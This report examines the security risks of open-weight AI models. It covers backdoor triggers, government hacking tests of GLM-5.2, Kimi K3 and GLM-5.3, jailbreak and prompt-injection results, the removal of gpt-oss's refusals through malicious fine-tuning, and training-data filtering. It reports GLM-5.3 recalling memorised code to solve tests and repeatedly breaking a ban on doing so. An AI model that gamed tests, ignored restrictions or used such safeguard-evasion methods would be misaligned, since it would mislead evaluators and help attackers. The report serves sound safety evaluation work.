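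Even extensive testing can miss rare failures. If a model passes n randomly chosen tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 0.03%, which would mean up to 24 bad answers a day across Airbnb's 80,000 daily exchanges.

A deliberate trigger is much harder to find, because whoever planted it would choose something that testers are unlikely to type. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10¹⁵ such sequences, and a tester who tried a million every second would need more than 30 years to try them all. Testers can narrow the search by guessing which topics or customers an attacker would care about, but finding nothing would not prove that the model had no backdoor. Further training may not remove a backdoor, so a product such as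 Composer 2 could inherit one from the model it is built on.

Ordinary weaknesses are easier to establish than hidden ones. According to the South China Morning Post, CAISI's 2025 evaluation found DeepSeek weaker on security than leading American models, including GPT-5. Such a weakness may come from carelessness or a smaller safety budget, and is not by itself evidence that anyone planted it.

Companies can still limit the damage a bad model could do. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and uses several overlapping guardrails. It also checks that each model file matches the one the developer published, which detects tampering in transit but not anything the developer did in training. Airbnb's use of American servers protects customers' data, because model weights cannot contact anyone by themselves. The protection is weaker for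 an agent that can send messages or run code, since a backdoored model could make the agent send the data elsewhere.

A closed American model is just as hard to interpret as a Chinese open-weight model, and its developer can change it quickly. A company that runs downloaded weights at least knows that it is using the same model it tested.

### Apertus, OLMo and what outsiders can check

Fully open models give outsiders more to examine. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025 in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, intermediate versions saved during training, the training code, and the means to rebuild the training data from public sources. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, went further with OLMo and made the training data itself downloadable. The largest model in its November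 2025 OLMo 3 series has 32 billion parameters.

Both projects trained on Nvidia accelerators. The Swiss team used Alps, the supercomputing centre's public machine in Lugano. Full openness freed the projects' users from depending on a secretive model developer, but it did not reduce the dependence on Nvidia and TSMC.

Neither model can replace the leading Chinese ones for difficult programming. The larger Apertus has less than a tenth of GLM-5.2's parameters and a fortieth of Kimi K3's. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but the developers of the larger models also spend far more on the later training that teaches a model to reason and use tools. Smaller models are cheaper to host. At two bytes per parameter, the larger Apertus takes up 140 GB and fits on two 80 GB accelerators with 20 GB to spare. A company might reasonably use one for a narrow job such as summarising support calls, after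 fine-tuning it and comparing the results.

Investigators who have the training data don't have to guess at triggers by questioning the model. Apertus learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so its data contain at most 15 trillion different three-token sequences, compared with the 10¹⁵ that are possible. A computer can search the data for rare phrases that are repeatedly followed by odd text, without running the model. Investigators can also look for private information, copyrighted books, and test questions that would have inflated the model's scores. If they find a suspicious behaviour, they can check the model's intermediate versions to see when it first appeared and what the model was learning from at the time. With enough computing power, they can retrain the model without the suspect documents.

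None of this guarantees a clean model. An attacker could use a trigger that depends on meaning, such as any mention of a certain event, and spread it across documents that each look normal. Nobody can read 15 trillion tokens, and repeating the full training run costs too much for most laboratories. Outsiders also have to trust that the developer published the data it actually used, or retrain at least part of the model to check.

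## Tests of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Outsiders with only a model's weights cannot see how it was trained, but they can measure what it can do. Governments have concentrated on testing for hacking ability, because criminals can use a model that breaks into computers as soon as they download it. CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain, both government bodies, do much of the public testing. Between June and August 2026 they had three Chinese models to assess, each better at hacking than the one before.

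### How the institutes test a downloadable model

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It avoided Z.ai's service because a host can add filters or change settings, and CAISI wanted to test the model that anyone with a private copy would have. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

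The testers had to query the closed models through their developers' services. For the tests of ability, CAISI used versions with the system-level safeguards, such as filters around the model, switched off, because a model that could do a task but refused would otherwise have looked incapable. CAISI left every model's trained-in safeguards in place. These tests therefore compare what the models can do, and the public would get less help from the closed models than the results suggest.

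The main hacking test is ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack. CAISI counts how many of 16 milestones the exploit reaches, from crashing V8 to running any code the attacker likes, so a model can score 30% without completing an attack.

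AISI also runs simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

### What 400 points mean

CAISI combines the results of many tests with a method that psychologists developed for exams, item response theory. Every model has an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

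p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI calculates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which lets it compare models that did not take exactly the same tests.

The odds of success are p ÷ (1 − p), so even chances are odds of 1. Under the formula, the odds equal e^(θ − δ), and a given gap in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI sets the scale so that 400 points correspond to a factor of ten, as chess ratings do:

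new odds = old odds × 10^(points ÷ 400)

The same gap in ability can look small on easy tests and very large on hard ones. If one model succeeds at a task half the time, a model 400 points weaker has a tenth of the odds, or 0.1, so its chance of success is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%. On an easier task, where the stronger model succeeds 99% of the time, the weaker one succeeds 91% of the time.

GLM-5.2's scores fit this pattern. It scored 98.6% on a set of school competition mathematics problems, slightly more than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but only 21.4% on ExploitBench, where Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%.

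### GLM-5.2

CAISI judged in July that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. It was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall capability and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking ability. The strongest closed models were well ahead. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Claude Mythos Preview 57.2%. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, only to vetted defenders since April.

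Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on programming, but the model did worse in CAISI's tests. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI programming test that no developer can have trained on, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

Early private tests had produced more alarming headlines. SecureWorld's *Alert* put GLM-5.2 in roughly the same range as Mythos, based partly on tests by the security firm Semgrep. Those tests measured whether a model could find flaws in code. GLM-5.2 fell far behind on ExploitBench, which gives the model a known flaw and measures whether it can use that flaw in an attack.

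In CAISI's tests of safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, each of which could run to 300 messages. People routinely build exploits to test their own systems, and an attacker has no reason to reveal a different purpose. CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on misuse, because people who have the weights can do more than reword their requests.

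GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed wrong answer counts against a model's safeguards as much as a correct one, and the test can't show whether GLM-5.2 would help anyone make a biological weapon.

Resistance to hijacking matters to companies that want to build agents on a Chinese model. In a hijacking attack, somebody hides instructions in an email or document, hoping the agent will obey them. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models.

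### Kimi K3

CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July and updated it in August (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They ran only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted. When the assessment was first published, Moonshot AI still offered the model only as a hosted service.

In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2, with a standard error of 0.9. Neither document explains the difference between the two GLM-5.2 scores, which is larger than chance would usually produce, so the institutes may have changed some setting. A gap of two or three points between separate reports is therefore not good evidence that one model is better. Kimi K3's eight-point lead is more convincing because it is larger and both scores come from the same report.

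None of Kimi K3's exploits achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The leading closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. By the rule of three from the last section, zero successes in 41 tries is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 7% on similar flaws.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had completed it in six or seven of ten.

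A success rate of one in ten is poor for ordinary work but may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 50% at seven attempts and 90% at 22. The 10% estimate is very uncertain, because a model with a true rate of 1% or 40% could also succeed once in ten attempts.

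An attacker could keep trying like this only if nobody noticed the failures. The Last Ones has no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms. It also has a built-in path to the goal, and the attacker starts inside the network. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody gives it a way in. This test cannot show how it would perform against a bank with a security team on duty.

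### The lag behind closed models

AISI measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding the earliest closed model that performed about as well and counting the months between the two releases. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks, a lag of four months. On the simulated networks it only matches Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

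The networks provide weaker evidence because AISI has fewer of them. A model that stops halfway may also have the hacking skill but lack the persistence for a long job. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it thinks it has slightly underestimated them.

In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, who thinks much of the danger comes from the software around a model. That software can give a model access to tools and files and permission to run code, and attackers can build better versions of it than the testers used.

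The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one run of 100 million tokens on the network cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for hacking even when it came out. Because cost per run doesn't account for such differences in performance, AISI also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28.

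AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. If a closed developer gives defenders a strong new model first, the defenders can use it to find flaws before attackers have an open-weight model of the same strength. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software this way.

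Finding a flaw protects users only after someone has repaired it and they have installed the repair. In a hypothetical case, defenders find a flaw on the day a closed model is released, programmers take two months to write a patch, and a hospital takes three more to install it. If open models lag closed ones by six months, the hospital has a month to spare, but if the lag is four months, attackers have a month to use the flaw.

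In June GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind closed models, but Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high on ExploitBench because closed models had improved so quickly in April. AISI warned that its figures did not show whether open-weight developers could repeat that jump.

### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks. During that time, Z.ai would test and strengthen its safety controls and give selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

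Z.ai opened the hosted version of the model to other customers on 19 August and planned to release the weights on 28 August, according to 聯合新聞網's *智譜GLM-5.3 API正式上線 下周開源權重、定價同上一代*. The partners therefore had access five days before other customers. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* confirms that the weights were released about two weeks after the announcement, as promised.

The two-week delay was still useful because, before the weights were out, Z.ai could watch what its hosted customers did and could have cancelled the release if a partner had found something alarming. But two weeks is very little time to repair widely used software. In the hospital example, the delay would cut the month of exposure in half.

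Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to stay registered while they use the companies' most capable hacking models, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Z.ai may have kept some influence over large hosting companies through the model's licence, though the licence would not stop a criminal with a private copy. IlSoftware.it reports that it requires some hosting companies above a revenue threshold to pass a Z.ai security review. DeepLearning.AI says it is the permissive MIT licence, which has no such condition. But the DeepLearning.AI article also puts the model's parameter count at less than half the figure on the download page, so it is probably the less reliable source.

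Z.ai reports in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. The 0.7-point lead is within the margin of error for a test of 1,507 tasks, though Z.ai calls the result state of the art.

GLM-5.3's gains on exploitation are much harder to dismiss. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than twice GLM-5.2's result. On another test, ExploitGym, it solved 130 of 869 tasks in six hours, while GLM-5.2 solved 39 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293.

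All of this improvement came from further training of the base model that GLM-5.2 also uses. According to the card, the hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai had expected, although Axios reports that the company deliberately trained the model on such tasks. Two months of additional training by a well-equipped laboratory more than doubled the exploit scores. A government or a wealthy criminal group could in principle do the same with published weights, so a model may later become more capable than tests on release day showed.

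### Anthropic's report and its interests

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September, in the report by Fasano and colleagues. They consider GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits and conclude that it significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though they accept that defenders can benefit from it too. They got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques that failed against Claude models.

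Anthropic had a financial interest in this conclusion. GLM-5.3 is a cheaper rival to its closed models, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reported that the company was still considering its share sale. Nvidia has the opposite interest, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more open models. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, presents Huang and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the main opponents in the dispute.

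The numbers can be checked against other people's. Anthropic made 410 attempts on ExploitBench with each model, and GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of them and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. That is 12% against 14%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Scores from CAISI, the joint assessment and Z.ai tell much the same story, although the three used different settings:

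| Model | CAISI, July | UK AISI / CAISI, July | Z.ai, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 24% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 32% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | – | – | 54.4% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 76.5% |
| Fable 5 | – | – | 78.0% |

Z.ai and Anthropic closely agree about GLM-5.3's ability, but both benefit if people believe it is powerful, because Z.ai wants customers and Anthropic wants restrictions on models like it. CAISI's assessment therefore counts for more. On 17 September, it called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Open-weight developers had repeated April's jump in capability by August.

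Comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview makes the Chinese model look closer to the frontier than it was, because Mythos Preview was no longer the best closed model by then. Fifty exploits in 410 attempts works out to about five in 41, while the leading closed models in the joint assessment managed 20. Fable 5, which the US government had suspended in June over its hacking ability, also scored far higher than GLM-5.3 in Z.ai's own table.

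Anthropic's most worrying result came from a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Researchers gave it public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw, and it combined the two into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of the model's work, and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. People who install updates late are exposed to this kind of attack, because attackers can use the disclosure of a flaw to work out where to look.

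### Tests in October

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, asked GLM-5.3 to carry out thirteen multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models had completed nine of ten and twelve of twelve scenarios in separate tests. The scenarios were not identical, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

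Irregular also looked at how GLM-5.3 found flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model recalled the original code from its training, which contributed to the answer. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the recalled code provided an early clue in some runs and only supported what the model had already worked out in others. Irregular had seen closed models do the same.

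Remembering a program's correct code helps a model find flaws planted for a test, but not flaws that were already there. Scores on well-known programs with public code, such as V8, may therefore exaggerate what a model can do elsewhere. Memory can't explain all of GLM-5.3's ability, however, because Anthropic's researchers used it to find previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and chain them into an attack.

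In another test, Irregular forbade GLM-5.3 to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so. A company that wants to use the model as an agent has its own reason to worry about this, because an agent that ignores one restriction to finish a job may ignore others.

Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October and found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute does not sell models, and its finding agrees with Z.ai's claim.

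### Recorded misuse

These are all laboratory results, and there is little public evidence of criminals using the three models. In August, the security firm Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios reported the finding but did not say which model the agents ran on. An open-source agent can use a closed model, so the attack may not have relied on published weights.

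Misuse of closed models is better documented. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which attackers used Claude. Anthropic could compile these cases because the attackers' requests passed through its servers. Nobody has such a record when attackers run a model on their own machines. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that many attackers had avoided the best models for fear of exposing their methods and targets, and that GLM-5.2 removed that fear. He may be right, but his claim is hard to test without such records.

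Defenders have reasons to publicise their use of open-weight models, so it is easier to see. Z.ai says its models have found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, though nobody outside the company has confirmed this figure. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help.

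## OpenAI's gpt-oss and safeguards built into weights

Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 to refuse openly malicious requests, but anyone who has the weights can try to train the refusals away. OpenAI had to plan for this in August 2025, when it published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. It had kept the weights of its main models private since GPT-3. An ordinary safety test would have measured how gpt-oss behaved as released. OpenAI also tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible, to learn what other people could turn it into.

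### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build an equally good model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward.

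They first rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests. Trained-in refusals are therefore almost no obstacle to an attacker like this one, and less skilled people can simply download the result of somebody else's work. Hundreds of gpt-oss versions without guardrails have appeared since the release, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

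OpenAI then tried to raise the model's abilities. For biology, it trained the model to use a web browser and to solve expert-written and laboratory problems. For hacking, it used 264 challenges from competitions in which players break into deliberately flawed programs.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If gpt-oss was no better than o3 even after malicious training, it was presumably below High as well.

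| Biology test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | 20% | above |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% (strong expert), 80% (experts' most common answers) | between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert), 54% (strong expert) | below both |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (strong expert) | below |

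A strong expert here is one at the 80th percentile of those tested. The altered model beat o3 by one point on practical know-how and did worse on the other tests. That lead means little, because o3 scores higher on the same test in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers a slightly later version of gpt-oss. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, and the altered model scored about the same as o3 on average.

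Malicious training barely improved the model's hacking. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and on five simulated networks neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help. Most failures had little to do with security, such as misjudging how long a command would run, misusing tools, or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code in private, but not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

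The jump in exploit scores from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 suggests that this result depends a good deal on the attacker and the starting model. Z.ai is an experienced lab working on its own, newer model, and it probably spent far more than the attacker OpenAI imagined. But a company like Z.ai can publish its model, which an attacker can then use without having the company's resources.

### What the outside reviewers could check

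OpenAI asked three outside parties to criticise the method: SecureBio, the academic Daniel Kang, and METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. The review improved the tests. For example, an early version of the test on published procedures had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. OpenAI also wrote the test on unpublished procedures, with help from scientists who described their own work.

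OpenAI would consider only those METR suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to show OpenAI its account of the review before publishing it. METR says these conditions changed none of its conclusions, though it removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request. The threat model did not cover a well-funded company, such as a biology start-up, retraining gpt-oss and publishing the result.

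OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR's table shows eight. The difference is probably METR's request for clear criteria for calling a model High, which METR considers only partly met. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but would not reveal them or the reasons behind them.

This matters because o3 was close to the threshold for High capability in biology. It had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests and fell short only on the one covering published procedures. Nearly three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had decided to treat another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. When a company places a model just below a threshold, outsiders need to know where that threshold is. The new test on unpublished procedures gives some reassurance, since o3 falls short of the experts there too.

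Even so, OpenAI did more than its competitors. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable tests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release.

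### Marginal risk and a moving baseline

OpenAI's second argument was that gpt-oss posed little marginal risk because it would add little to what people could already download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for the additional risk of intentional misuse from open models, compared with closed models or older technologies such as web search. The paper introduced the idea because many studies had shown that a model could give harmful information but had not checked whether a search engine would give the same information.

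A full assessment under their framework has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Work out the risk that exists without open models.
3. Work out which defences already exist.
4. Produce evidence of the added risk.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

OpenAI put most of its effort into the first and fourth steps. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and the altered gpt-oss scored three to five points higher on SecureBio's tests. While OpenAI was still testing, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. gpt-oss had not changed, but with those two models in the comparison, no open model was consistently best at biology, and OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art.

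The comparison was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI gave its own model malicious training but compared it with rivals that had none. This makes gpt-oss appear to add more danger than it did, since the same training could presumably have made the rivals more dangerous too.

The trouble with the method appears when everybody uses it. Suppose that every developer may release a model that is at most 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available. After n such releases the risk is

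starting risk × 1.1ⁿ

In this invented example, 12 releases would roughly triple the risk and 24 would multiply it almost tenfold, even though every developer had followed the rule. Companies' actual policies leave this possible. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, found them inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with the world before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. Risk can build up this way only under the second comparison, because its baseline rises with each release.

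The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* also objects to the marginal-risk argument on moral grounds. It compares the argument to the excuse that everyone else is doing it, and complains that the argument makes a habit of behaviour that developers should be coordinating to avoid. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds that total risk can rise even when a new model is no more capable than the old ones. For instance, if a model sometimes gives bad medical advice, more users will probably mean more harm.

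Supporters of open models can answer that withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can download an equally good one. On this view, comparing a new model with those already available correctly measures the effect of one release, even if the combined effect of many releases is alarming. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* goes further and treats restrictions as a last resort that needs confident evidence. Defences can also improve between releases, so a more capable model does not necessarily make the world more dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues expect marginal risk to change as defences do.

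The last point is more reassuring for some dangers than for others. Programmers can repair a flaw in software within weeks or months. In a July 2026 company statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that biology may favour attackers much more, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a vaccine campaign takes years. He wants testing before release to settle the question. Anthropic sells closed models, but the argument about vaccines does not depend on that.

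The obvious fix is to add a fixed limit to the comparison, so that a small increase is acceptable only while the total stays below some level. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering both the increase and the total, and warn that a series of releases could together reach High without any large jump. OpenAI applied both tests to gpt-oss, so the objection does not show that this release was a mistake. But it makes keeping the High threshold secret harder to defend, because that threshold is the only part of the argument that doesn't change when competitors release something new.

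The baseline for hacking has since risen a lot. In August 2025, no model completed any of OpenAI's simulated attacks unaided. The following July, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated network in one of ten attempts. The simulations differ, so the two results don't measure the change exactly. But a developer comparing a new model with the best open-weight one would now use GLM-5.3, and could release a model that would have seemed reckless to release when the comparison was DeepSeek R1. The change in biology is harder to judge because CAISI did not check whether GLM-5.2's answers were right.

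### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A safeguard in a published model is more useful if it still works on private copies that no developer supervises. Developers usually try to suppress dangerous knowledge after a model has learned it, but further training restores it. They could instead remove the relevant documents from the data before training, so that the model never learns the dangerous material.

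*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filter has two stages. The first passes any document that contains fewer than two words from a list of terms such as "pathogen". More than nine in ten documents passed. The second stage, a small classifier, reads the remaining documents and tries to separate dangerous material from ordinary biology. Running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

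The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the word list had caught, 8.4% of the main training set. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase of training, where it cut the share of discarded documents from 9.4% to 5%. Much of what the filters discarded was harmless, yet the team saw no loss of ability outside the filtered subject in tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

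The team measured dangerous knowledge with published questions on topics close to biological weapons but not themselves hazardous. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. An attack used 305 million tokens of scientific papers and ran for up to 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights after a batch of text. The filtered models still had much less of this knowledge than the unfiltered model had at the start. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after training, have usually failed within a few hundred steps.

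Filtering also kept working after harmless fine-tuning. When the team trained the filtered models further on Wikipedia articles, they learned nothing dangerous. The same training quickly disabled another safeguard, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous text. A company such as Airbnb, which fine-tunes models on its own data, could therefore disable circuit breaking without meaning to.

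The ten-thousand-step attack took about 17 hours on two 141 GB accelerators, which would cost about $150 at the rental price given earlier for GLM-5.2's servers. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a budget several thousand times larger. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker little, and think good data may be the real obstacle. The documents and questions they borrowed had cost an earlier team over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. Nobody has established how much of it an attacker would need.

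Filtering the training data fails when an attacker can put the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a paper abstract containing the answer to each, and the models trained on filtered data answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this until the team combined the supplied abstracts with further training. None of the defences they tried, alone or together, withstood that combination.

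The team points out that an attacker who can find the right paper might not need the model. But experts search better than novices, and a model that was not trained on a subject may likewise search badly. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. The question matters for agents because they usually have a browser.

The team also trained models on false biology, hoping that false information would be harder to correct than missing information. This worked no better than filtering alone and often increased the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The team suspects that even false text taught the models enough about the subject to guess well.

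### Why gpt-oss learned the biology anyway

OpenAI also filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. The halving made no substantial difference. After OpenAI removed the model's refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way.

A rough calculation suggests why. If a filter removes each document with probability r, and k documents contain a certain fact, the chance that at least one of them survives is

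1 − rᵏ

When r is 50% and five documents contain the fact, the chance is 97%. When r is 99%, it falls to 5%. But if 1,000 documents contain the fact, a 99% filter will almost certainly miss some of them. The formula is only a guide, because a model usually has to be trained on a fact more than once to learn it, and filters tend to miss similar documents together. Still, it shows that a filter has to remove nearly every document containing a fact, and that filtering works best on knowledge that few people write about.

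O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise scientific knowledge that appears in a small part of the data, such as some of the biology relevant to weapons. They suspect it fails for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything, because a model can pick these up almost anywhere in the data. Other researchers found that models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate.

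Filtering training data is poorly suited to preventing hacking. To attack a program, a model has to read code, work out what it does, run it, and notice when it misbehaves, and programmers use the same skills to repair software. A developer could delete guides to breaking into computers, but deleting everything that teaches these skills would ruin the model for programming, one of its main uses. The failures that OpenAI saw in gpt-oss were mostly in planning and using tools, which every developer of agents is trying to improve. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attack and defence as an open question in research on filtering.

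An attacker can also give a model much of the information it needs, as testers do in ExploitBench when they supply the patch for each flaw. The biology filter failed in a similar situation, when the prompt contained the missing information.

### Modular training and what remains unmeasured

Filtering removes the same knowledge for every user, including vaccine researchers, who need some of the same biology as an attacker. Modular training aims to keep a particular kind of knowledge in a separable part of the model, which a developer could leave out of the published weights and offer only to approved users. Amodei cites research on it by Anthropic and the software company AE Studio as a promising way to make open-weight models safer, but his statement gives no results to show that the method would withstand the attacks in *Deep Ignorance*. Tests would mainly need to check whether enough of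 the knowledge leaks into the published part for an attacker to rebuild the rest easily.

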